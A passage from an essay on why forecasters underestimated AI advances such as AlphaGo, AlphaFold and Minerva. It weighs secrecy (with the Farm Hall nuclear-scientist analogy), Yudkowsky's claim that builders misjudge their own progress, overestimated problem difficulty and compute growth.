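A company can also announce a result but withhold the method. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 "barely resembled a methods talk". Outsiders then know that a group has moved ahead but find it harder to judge how far its method will go.

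Wartime secrecy produced a much larger error. In August 1945, ten captured German nuclear scientists heard on the BBC that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. *Bomb Apologetics* says they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. The British were secretly recording their conversations at Farm Hall, an English manor. In Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, Horst Korsching said the bomb proved that Americans could cooperate "on a tremendous scale", which he thought would have been impossible in Germany.

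The scientists had no access to the American project, but they also seem to have assumed that a program like their own was about the best anyone could do. *Bomb Apologetics* says they soon developed a self-serving explanation of their failure, which is a reason to be cautious about any forecaster's account of his own mistake. Levy explained his mistake by saying he had not foreseen a genius, which is more flattering to him than attributing it to his belief about expert knowledge.

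### When the builders are wrong too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was more confident than Christiano that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people who make an advance often think it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought uranium had only about a 10% chance of sustaining a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

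Yudkowsky concluded that outsiders have even less chance of seeing an advance coming. Progress depends on knowledge that the leading group has and most people don't. Unless they allow for ideas they have never heard of, they will treat their own inability to see a solution as evidence that nobody else is close to one. This resembles reference-group neglect, but it doesn't require people to overrate their own ability.

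The examples show that builders can be badly wrong, but not that they usually are, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which a pessimist soon succeeded. It would be at least as easy to list inventors who expected success within two years and never achieved it. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that experts can also overrate a method they helped create. Wright, moreover, made his remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and we know of it because he told the story later.

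The claim is hard to test on AlphaGo, AlphaFold or Minerva, because their developers do not seem to have published dated forecasts of their own success. AlphaFold 2 comes closest to fitting it, because in 2018 the team had not yet designed the system and could hardly have known when it would work. But DeepMind's Go researchers already had strong results by late 2014 and expected to improve on them, so their later success may have surprised them much less than it surprised Levy.

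### Misjudging the problem instead of the competitors

A simpler explanation for many of these errors is that forecasters overestimated how hard the problems were. AlQuraishi wrote afterwards that protein structure prediction had turned out to be easier in some ways than researchers expected. The weather specialists likewise misjudged what neural networks could learn about the atmosphere. In both cases, most of the error would have remained even if forecasters had known about every competing group.

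Difficulty and competition are partly linked, because how hard a problem looks depends on the methods a forecaster knows. MATH looked out of reach to people who considered only larger versions of existing models, but much easier to the team that built Minerva. Those people could have corrected their estimate either by thinking harder about the problem or by asking what Google's researchers might try.

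Forecasters may also have underestimated the growth of computing power. This fits Hanson's projection, which implied an absurd amount of computation before human-level AI, and it partly fits Sempere's surprise at GPT-3. It fits AlphaGo and Minerva less well. Even small versions of both did much better than earlier trends implied, so knowing the future price of computing would not have been enough to predict either result.

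The best way to separate these explanations would be to ask forecasters how many groups are working on a problem, how much effort each is making and how likely each is to succeed. Half could answer before predicting the result and half afterwards, as in the second experiment by Cain and colleagues. If those who considered other groups first made higher and more accurate forecasts, neglect would be a good explanation. No published study of AI forecasting seems to have done this.

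The nearest substitute for a direct test of whether forecasters overlook other researchers is the Metaculus tournament that included questions about the number of AI research papers. Forecasters tended to predict too many papers, even though they underestimated benchmark scores. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, and secret projects don't publish papers, but people who habitually forgot about other researchers should have predicted too few.
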